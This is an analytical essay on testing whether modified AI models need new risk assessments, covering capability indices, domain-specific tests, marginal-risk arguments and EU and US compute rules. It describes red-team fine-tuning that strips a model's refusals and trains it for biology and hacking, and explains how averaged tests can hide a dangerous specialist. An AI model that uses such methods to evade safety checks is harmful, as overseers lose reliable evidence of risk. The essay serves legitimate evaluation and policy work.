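The statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* outlines how this works. Models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. These definitions depend on each other, so a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The procedure can also compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models link them. That helps when the reference model is a year or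 two old and testers have since abandoned the benchmarks used to test it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes it for forecasting and for detecting sudden accelerations in AI progress, which are different tasks from judging whether a modified model is safe to release. Doing well on a hard mathematics benchmark can raise a model's place on the scale as much as doing well on a hard hacking benchmark, because the weights reflect a benchmark's difficulty and not the danger of the skills it tests.

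One number is also probably not enough. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four skills, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty cannot represent. It also cites an Epoch AI analysis in which benchmark scores reflected more than general capability even when only AI models were compared.

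### Distances between capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues designed their distance measures to determine when a modified model counts as a new one under the AI Act, not whether it is more dangerous. They represent each model by a capability profile, which lists its level in each of four broad cognitive domains. Each level reflects how hard tasks can get before the model starts to fail them. They expect comparisons of these profiles to depend less on the choice of benchmarks than comparisons of individual answers.

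Let *o*ᵢ be the original model's level in domain *i* and *a*ᵢ the altered model's level. The study defines two distances between the profiles:

- **L1 distance:** *d*₁ = ∑ |*a*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|, the sum of all the changes.
- **L-infinity distance:** *d*∞ = max |*a*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|, the largest single change.

The vertical bars drop the sign of each change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts changes in every capability and because successive changes add up. Suppose a developer first raises a model's maths level by 12 and later its cyber level by 12. The L1 distance from the original is 12 after the first change and 24 after the second, while the L-infinity distance is 12 both times. With an L-infinity limit of 15, the model could gain 12 levels in one capability after another and never count as new. If the developer later removes the extra maths ability, the L1 distance falls back to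 12. L1 works this way only if the regulator keeps measuring from the original model rather than from each new version.

The study sets no threshold for either distance because it identifies no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. It adds that policymakers may want to know how many models would count as new at each possible threshold, but it had no data on this.

### The aggregate verdicts on models A to D

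The table applies these measures to the four invented models, using their six benchmark scores as proxies for capability levels. The third column averages only the biology and cyber scores, to roughly imitate Anthropic's older rule.

| Model | Change in plain average | Change in biology and cyber average | L1 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: customer-service version | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
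| B: cyber specialist | −0.3 | +5 | 26 | 12 |
| C: maths tutor | +2 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| D: safeguards removed | −0.3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The plain average does very badly. With no margin, it fails only the maths tutor and passes both the cyber specialist and the model without safeguards. With a margin of 2 points, it passes all four. B's cyber score rose by 12 points, but its average fell because its other scores dropped by a total of 14.

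The L1 distance seems to do much better, though partly by luck. Any threshold between 12 and 26 would pick out B alone, but more than half of B's distance comes from abilities it lost. A more skilful developer could add the same hacking ability without damaging anything else. That model would be more dangerous than B, but it would have an L1 distance of 12 and an average 2 points above the base, the same as the maths tutor.

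B and C have the same L-infinity distance. On all four measures, any threshold low enough to flag D would also flag A.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They recommend capability profiles for detecting broad changes, and accept that a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks would not count as new. They suggest comparing individual answers if narrow changes matter more. Capability profiles are a reasonable way to decide when a general-purpose model has become a different product, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether a model needs a new assessment of its cyberattack capability.

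### What an aggregate test does well

The main drawback of a strict test is that experts spend their time on harmless improvements. An aggregate test avoids this by allowing small, scattered gains without a full assessment and requiring one only when overall capability rises substantially, which is roughly what happened with Opus 4.1.

Judging overall capability also takes little effort, because testers can automate all the benchmarks. The result is stable, because a lucky score on one benchmark barely changes the average. If one score rises by 3 points through chance alone, the average of 25 benchmarks rises by only 0.12 points. A strict test with a 2-point margin on each benchmark would fail the model because of that one score.

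The most worrying new abilities have often appeared in models that were better at nearly everything. A broad index can detect that kind of improvement even if nobody has thought of the particular danger, and so can a strict test with broad benchmarks. For a developer comparing successive general-purpose models, overall capability is therefore a fairly good guide to when the old risk analysis no longer applies.

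### The hidden specialist

The main objection is that averaging can hide a model's dangerous strength in one area, as it does with model B. In an average of *n* benchmarks, a gain of *g* on one benchmark adds only *g*/*n* to the total. B's 12-point gain adds 2 points to an average of six benchmarks and 0.3 to an average of 41, before subtracting any losses. An index may also omit the relevant tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* page describes a separate cyber index that includes cybersecurity benchmarks the general index leaves out. A model could improve greatly on those benchmarks without moving the general index.

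Defenders of aggregate tests can reply that such specialists are unusual because abilities tend to rise together. They are partly right, since a single index would be useless otherwise. But the tendency comes largely from models whose developers wanted them to be good at everything. Someone who fine-tunes a model for hacking deliberately breaks the pattern. Even a general update can produce very uneven gains, as the Firefox results for Opus 4.8 show.

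Another reply is to combine only the scores from risky domains, as Anthropic did in version 2.2. The maths tutor's harmless 12-point gain would then no longer count, but a specialist like B could still pass. B's average for biology and cyber rises by 5 points. On the invented scale, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, that is equivalent to about 3.2 times the effective compute, which is within the fourfold limit. B's cyber gain alone is equivalent to about 16 times and would fail. Anthropic could have avoided this by applying the limit to each domain separately, but the rule would then be a category test.

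Giving dangerous skills more weight is a further option. If the cyber score has weight *w* and the other five share the rest equally, B's total changes by

12*w* − 14(1 − *w*)/5 = 14.8*w* − 2.8.

With equal weights, *w* is about 0.17 and the total falls slightly. The total starts to rise once *w* passes 0.19, and exceeds a 2-point margin only when *w* passes 0.32. Cyber would then make up almost a third of the measure, leaving less weight for biology, so a model specialized in biological weapons could pass the test more easily.

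A better fix is to keep the general index and add a check for lopsided models. The check could follow Epoch AI's domain indices, which mostly keep each benchmark's difficulty from the general index but re-estimate the model's capability from its scores in one domain. If a derived model's cyber index had risen much more than its general index, testers would have good reason to look more closely, even if its overall capability had not changed. The maths tutor would still pass if maths was not one of the domains checked. This would take little more work than the index itself, although someone would have to choose the domains and decide how large a gap to tolerate.

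## The case for testing only dangerous domains

A domain index can detect a model specialised in hacking that a general index misses. A category test drops the general index altogether. Testers compare the two models only in domains where AI could contribute to severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. If *D* is the set of benchmarks from those domains, the derived model passes when *g*ᵢ ≤ *ε* for every benchmark *i* in *D*. Gains in other domains are ignored, so the test does not limit how much a maths tutor can improve at maths.

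The argument for testing only dangerous domains is mostly that it keeps restrictions in proportion to risk. A model that only writes better French is no more dangerous than before, so the test lets it through. Losses in harmless skills also can't hide a dangerous gain, as they can when scores are averaged across all domains. A developer with only two or three domains to cover can spend weeks drawing out a model's full ability in each. And when a model fails, the developer knows what kind of harm to worry about and which experts to consult.

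OpenAI and Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, have both published accounts of open-weight releases that relied heavily on tests of this kind. The models were new rather than modified, and the companies used the results to decide whether to publish the weights at all, whereas the EU Code's parity test determines only how much assessment a model needs.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

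OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller sibling on 5 August 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any of these domains.

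That finding covers only the version OpenAI published, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model. OpenAI therefore also asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have trained a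 comparable model from scratch.

The researchers compared these versions with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though not on every test.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
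| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
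| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

This was a looser standard than a strict comparison within each domain. A lead of 3 to 5 points would fail a test with a 2-point margin, and the significant lead in troubleshooting probably would too. OpenAI published no margin, so the decision depended on what counts as a significant advance. The real lead was probably smaller than the measured one, which supports the decision. The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models, and an attacker could presumably have improved those too.

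The attempt to train gpt-oss to hack better mostly failed. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within measurement error, and none of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. This is reassuring about gpt-oss but is weak evidence about later models. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines' safety essay, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance.

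### METR's review

METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, but the review was narrow (METR, 2025). OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR gave no opinion on whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this process changed none of its conclusions, though OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft.

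METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. Six were urgent, and METR counts five of those as implemented. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but not ProtocolQA, so a model's result there could largely determine whether it counted as High. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again.

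The sixth urgent recommendation was to give clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. So outsiders can see roughly how gpt-oss compares with other models, but not how close it came to the level at which OpenAI would have stopped the release.

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

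Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small two weeks later. The company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that neither model was at the frontier, so it mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models' handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising them, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

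The internal tests had three parts. The first tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, and their ability to apply it. The second covered ordinary misuse, including cases where the models used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Thinking Machines found the results of all three in line with those of other open-weight models.

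Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release:

- **Scale AI** looked for general violations of the model's rules.
- **Handshake AI** tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about suicide and eating disorders.
- **FAR.AI** tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- **Apollo Research** looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

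None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that posed by existing open models. Where safeguards were the issue, none found safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through the weapons and hacking tests. The fine-tuned versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

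The conclusion is plausible. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the open-weight model GLM 5.2 beats Inkling on most general benchmarks. On a test of work in a computer terminal, for example, GLM 5.2 scores 82.7% and Inkling scores 63.8%. But neither the model card nor the essay gives scores for the weapons and hacking tests, so readers cannot check the comparison that mattered most. The fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines describes it, also only removed refusals, whereas OpenAI trained its model to be better at the dangerous tasks as well.

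### Applying the method to a derived model

The same procedure works for a modified model. Testers choose the dangerous domains, remove refusals from the modified model and the reference model, and run both on the same tests with the same tools. If the weights will be public, testers should also train the modified model in each domain as a capable attacker would. They then compare the best results they got from each model.

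For a small modification, it may be enough to reuse the base model's test results. OpenAI later fine-tuned the gpt-oss models to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content according to a policy that the user supplies. It added no biological or cybersecurity data, and it decided that the worst-case results for gpt-oss also applied to the new models. This is sensible, because if researchers have already made the base model as capable in biology as they can, a light fine-tune on content moderation is unlikely to make it more capable.

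The shortcut works only if the modification stays within what the original testers considered. METR points out that the testers' scenario did not include a biology start-up that retrained gpt-oss extensively and then published the weights for others to use. Distillation from a much stronger teacher could also fall outside that scenario. In either case, an attacker could build on the modifier's work without having to do it themselves.

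### Comparing with the base or with the market

Neither gpt-oss nor Inkling had a base model in the usual sense, so their developers needed another reference for comparison. (Inkling's final phase of training did use data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).) The developer of a derived model can choose which reference to use, and that choice can change whether the model passes the test.

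Model B, the cyber specialist, scores 42 on the cyber exercises, 12 points more than its base. If people can already download a model that scores 45, B offers an attacker nothing new by that measure. If the best available model scores 35, B adds 7 points.

The case for using available models rests on marginal risk. An early official statement of it came in 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. In its report on open-weight models, NTIA defined marginal risks as the additional risks that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or other technologies. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

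1. It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
2. It is greater than the risk from technologies outside AI, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. Most commenters on its approach agreed, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. NTIA was considering policy towards open models as a class, but developers now apply much the same reasoning to individual releases, where the third condition matters most.

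At its best, the argument is hard to resist. Suppose an attacker always picks the most capable tool available. If the best one scores *r* and a new model scores *m*, the release improves the attacker's options by

max(0, *m* − *r*).

When *m* is no higher than *r*, this is zero. Nobody can recall the older weights, so withholding the new model would protect no one, while researchers, small companies and people defending computer networks would lose whatever is useful about it. Comparing a model with its own base can't show this, because a developer may improve a very weak base by 12 points and still be far behind what anyone can download.

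The argument does require the reference model to be available on the same terms, so a hosted model is a poor reference for public weights. OpenAI's comparison showed that gpt-oss was mostly less capable than o3, a hosted model already judged to be below High. This is therefore a claim about the absolute level of danger, not really about marginal risk.

### Two weaknesses of an "available" reference

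A new model can match the best available score on every test even if no single available model matches it on all of them. For example, if one open model scores 50 in biology and 20 in hacking, and another scores 20 and 50, a model that scores 50 in both passes when testers compare it with the best score on each test. Similarly, in OpenAI's evidence on gpt-oss, some open model came close on most biology tests, but the model that came close was Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and DeepSeek R1 on laboratory protocols.

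A defender can reply that an attacker can use both models, each for what it does well. This reply is convincing when a plan breaks into separate steps, but less so when one long task needs both skills at once.

A model that is already available may still be dangerous. NTIA itself warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that, because developers share no common standard, one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. Every other developer can then cite the careless release as a reference model.

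The EU Code is stricter than a marginal-risk argument because its parity test requires the reference model to be safe. A marginal-risk argument requires only that the derived model be as safe as an available model, whether or not that model is acceptably safe.

### How small gains add up

Each release that passes can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows a gain of one point over the previous version. If *s*₀ is the original score and *s*ₖ the score of version *k*, the rule requires

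*s*ₖ ≤ *s*ₖ₋₁ + 1.

If each version may score at most one point above the previous one, then *s*₁₀ ≤ *s*₀ + 10 after ten versions. A model that began with 30 on the cyber exercises can therefore reach 40 without failing a test. If every version must instead stay within one point of the original, then *s*₁₀ ≤ *s*₀ + 1, and the tenth version can score at most 31. In general, if the test allows a gain of *ε*, *n* versions can gain *nε* when each is compared with the previous version, but only *ε* when each is compared with the original.

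When the reference is the best model on the market, *n* includes every developer's releases. If three developers each published four models a year, and each model scored one point above the best so far, the baseline would rise by 12 points that year without any of them doing anything that looked reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High in this way with no obvious jump, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk.

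The models used as references have changed over time. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model for writing and analysing code, uses gpt-oss-120b as one of its three reference models. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b partly because of a comparison with earlier open models. Meta's model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, against 7 to 11 for the references, and Meta concluded that release was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

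Meta's scores were mostly at or below those of the best reference, so this case is evidence that the reference set changes, but not that danger steadily rises. Meta's analysis is weaker where it leaves out malicious fine-tuning, on the assumption that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. Once weights are public, one expert can fine-tune the model and publish the result for everyone else. Meta says it intends to include such fine-tuning in future evaluations.

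A fixed reference would stop the creep, but nearly every new model would soon fail the comparison. A more workable rule would let the reference move and add a fixed ceiling. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss roughly matched this approach, since one concerned an absolute threshold and the other existing open models. The ceiling would be more reassuring if OpenAI published it.

### Can a model that passed become a reference?

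Suppose a company fully assesses version 1 of a model, clears version 2 by comparing it with version 1, and then wants to clear version 3 by comparing it with version 2. The EU Code does not directly say whether the company can do this, but its text suggests an answer.

Samwald and colleagues require any reference model released after the Code to have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Version 2 had no outside evaluation, so it seems not to qualify. The company could argue that version 2 went through every step that applied to it, because the Code excused the company from finding outside evaluators.

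That argument is hard to reconcile with the Code's rule for a reference model that loses its status, which can require the company to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for version 2. If parts of the process remain, version 2 can hardly have completed it already. Companies are also supposed to interpret the Code by its purpose, which supports the same conclusion. The better reading is therefore that version 2 can't serve as a reference until the company does the work it skipped.

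Versions 3 and 10 must then both be compared with version 1. The company can still raise the baseline by fully assessing a later version, normally with outside evaluators. Capabilities can keep rising under this rule, but not far without a full assessment. On the looser reading, a company could release ten versions in a row without outside evaluation of any of them, unless one of the Code's other conditions required it.

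### Anthropic's approval rule

Anthropic deals with the same temptation through its decision procedure. Version 3.4 of its policy describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

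The policy attaches conditions to this argument. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must cover four further matters:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits there are in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

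Normally the chief executive and the staff member in charge of the policy approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

This is a good rule because "someone else would do it anyway" is a self-serving argument. Requiring more people to sign makes that argument harder to use casually. But the rule doesn't limit how much risk the board and trust may accept, and it leaves Anthropic to judge when marginal risk has played a major role.

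### Who chooses the domains?

A category test can catch only the dangers on its list, and the existing lists differ. OpenAI, Meta and the EU Code all include biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack. The Code also includes harmful manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's three tracked domains. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which the Code places under loss of control. Meta tested neither manipulation nor self-improvement as a catastrophic domain for its coding model. A derived model that was much better at manipulating voters could therefore pass one company's test and fail another's.

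Disagreement about borderline domains does not discredit the ones that everyone accepts, and developers can add domains as evidence of new dangers appears. Abilities that nobody predicted, such as in-context learning, are harder to handle. Samwald and colleagues require full assessments to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but developers who use a category test as a shortcut may skip that testing. The best remedy is probably to monitor a broad index as well.

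Most dangerous domains are also useful. Thinking Machines mentions a team that won a US government competition by fine-tuning a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Such a model would very likely fail a cyber test, since finding a vulnerability is the first step in exploiting it. As with the strict test, this result is reasonable if failure only leads to a fuller assessment, but banning models that fail would take tools away from defenders.

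### Does general skill carry over?

Ignoring ordinary skills is safe only if they don't contribute to dangerous ones, or if the tests catch the cases where they do. Evidence from gpt-oss suggests that the two are often connected. When its fine-tuned version failed hacking tasks, the cause was usually a general weakness. It managed time badly, used its tools poorly or abandoned promising approaches too soon. A derived model that overcame those weaknesses through training on office work might well become better at hacking without training on any hacking exercises.

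Biology may be different, because it depends more on specific facts. Thinking Machines suggests that developers could remove much of the dangerous knowledge from the training data while leaving general ability intact, and cites early research in which this worked. But it concedes that a capable model might work out what was removed. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. But halving those datasets is a mild step, so the result doesn't show that thorough filtering would fail.

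Supporters of category tests can reply, with good reason, that the tests measure the dangerous ability directly. If better maths or planning makes a model more dangerous, its score in the relevant domain should rise, and the model will fail the test. Testers therefore do not need a theory of how such skills contribute to the dangerous ability.

The reply depends on good tests, and current ones have gaps. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for key steps in making a weapon. Some tests are also too hard to detect progress. Without hints, both gpt-oss and o3 scored 0% on the simulated networks, so a derived model could improve substantially and still score 0%. Partial credit helps. None of the four models in Meta's report fully broke into any of ten practice machines, but they completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average, which is enough to tell them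 apart. A category test should use partial credit wherever complete success is rare.

### Models A to D under a category test

The table shows the verdicts for the four invented models, with biology and cyber as the dangerous domains and a margin of 2 points. The last two columns compare the models with invented open-weight models instead of the base. In the first of these columns, the best available open-weight models score 45 in both domains. In the second, they score only 30 in biology and 25 in cyber, which could happen if the base were a strong hosted model and its derivatives were the first of their kind with public weights.

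| Model | Biology gain over base | Cyber gain over base | Against its own base | Against strong open models | Against weak open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: customer-service version | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B: cyber specialist | −2 | +12 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C: maths tutor | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D: safeguards removed | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

When each modified model is compared with its own base, the category test does better than the strict or aggregate versions. It flags the cyber specialist, passes the maths tutor and is unaffected by a stray one-point difference on long documents. The other columns show how much the result depends on the reference. If strong open models are already available, even B passes. If they are not, the customer-service version fails even though its fine-tuning added no biological or cyber capability, because publishing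 its weights would give the public more of both than it had before.

Model D, without its safeguards, again gets the same result as the customer-service version in every column. This matters less if the developer tested the base model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and still found the risk acceptable, because D can then do little that the assessment did not already allow for. But if the developer relied on the refusals to make the base model acceptable, D's identical scores are no reason to release it.

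## The case for measuring the size of the change

Unlike the tests described so far, a compute proxy does not require anyone to run the finished model on benchmarks. The European Commission uses one to decide when an outsider who modifies a general-purpose model takes on legal duties for the result.

### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. If *C*₀ is the compute for the original training and *C*ₘ the compute for the modification, the criterion is

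*C*ₘ > *C*₀/3.

A modifier may not know *C*₀ and may have no way to estimate it. In that case, a fixed figure replaces the one-third share:

- **If the original model has systemic risk**, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- **For any other general-purpose model**, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

These figures are usually stricter than the real one-third share, because a model normally has to exceed 10²⁵ or 10²³ operations to belong to the relevant class. A modifier therefore has a reason to find out the true number.

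The European Commission chose a relative limit to treat large and small models equally, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. It expects a change above the limit to be significant and argues that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a change would affect systemic risk. It offers no measurements to support setting the limit at one third.

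According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office first suggested a much stricter limit for general-purpose models, fixed at about 3 × 10²¹ operations whatever the size of the original. The final fallback figure is about ten times higher.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines by December 2026, and its FAQ still gave the one-third rule in April. But enforcement has begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers.

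### A worked example

For many large language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training.

A hypothetical base model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a third of that is 6 × 10²³. If a small company then fine-tunes all the model's weights on 200 million tokens in three passes, it uses about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.006% of the original compute. The company would not become a provider under the criterion.

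The number of parameters is the same in both estimates, so it cancels out:

*C*ₘ/*C*₀ ≈ *D*ₘ/*D*₀.

For ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, the rule's threshold is therefore a third of the number of tokens the original developer trained on. In this example, the company would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to exceed it. If the company could not estimate the original compute, the fallback figure would lower the threshold to about 185 billion tokens, still roughly 300 times what it used.

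The guidelines allow an error of 30% in each estimate. If both estimates were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 0.18 or as high as 0.62 when the estimated ratio is one third. That uncertainty matters to a company near the limit, but not to one at 0.006%.

The hypothetical models A to D would normally also be far below the limit, because fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training.

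### Which computation counts

Distillation does not fit this scheme well because most of the computation went into training the teacher, and the European Commission does not require developers to count that training. For models with systemic risk, developers must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including examples they later discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. For other models, only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. A student model can therefore gain a great deal from its teacher while the official size of the change stays small.

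Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, but it does add to the model's total compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is now 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life. An outsider who did the same fine-tuning would have used a sixth of the original compute and, under the indicative criterion, would not become a provider.

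When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, it may be unclear who counts as the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### What happens above the limit

A modifier that exceeds the limit can still release the model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of those data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source releases can be exempt from some of these duties.

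A modifier has more duties if the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The modifier can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

A modifier below the limit normally has none of these duties. The limit is "indicative", which leaves some room for exceptions. The underlying standard is a significant change, and the Commission says it will always need to look at individual cases, so a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous could in principle count. But according to the FAQ, modifiers become providers when they use more than a third of the original compute, and it would be hard to blame a small company for relying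 on that.

### "Substantially modified" models in US state law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets a numerical threshold for which models it covers but not for how much change matters. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature adds that the report must come before deployment.

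SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so the phrase could cover changes that a compute limit would miss, such as removing safeguards, which takes little compute but has large effects. But developers must judge for themselves when a change is large enough to count. The stakes are fairly low, since a substantial modification leads to a new report, not a ban. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, while some of the law's other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

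The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, as well as any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The lower threshold makes sense because a distilled model benefits from the money already spent on the original. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

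California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had an explicit rule for derived models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over derivatives. For a base model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the compute limit was almost the same as the EU's one-third share. For a base model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, the EU limit would be more than five times higher. SB 1047 was also stricter about release, because it would have barred developers from making a model or its derivatives available if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

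### Why use compute at all

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a small company can find out whether it will have new duties before it spends any money. With a benchmark test, it might pay for the training and then discover that the modified model needs an assessment it can't afford.

A compute rule also requires no testing, and the calculation often takes a few minutes. Nobody has to choose benchmarks, get the model to perform at its best or decide which domains are dangerous. Across the hundreds of thousands of derived models online, most of which are probably harmless, this saves a lot of work.

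Another argument is that the original developer can foresee cheap modifications most easily. If anyone can make a change for a few hundred dollars, the developer can make the same change during its own assessment. OpenAI did something like this when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking before release. On this view, the original assessment should cover small changes, and only a very large change should require somebody else to do a new one. The Commission's reasoning about foreseeability also supports this view.

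This is a good argument for the one-third rule as a way to divide responsibility. It assumes only that the original developer has tested small changes, not that they are harmless.

### Large gains from small changes

Compute, however, is a poor measure of capability. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

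| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a maths competition | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 56.6% |

The competition has only 30 questions, so the score rose from 8 correct answers to 15, but scores on the other two tests rose as well. These scores exclude the effect of a separate technique that makes the model reason longer without changing its weights.

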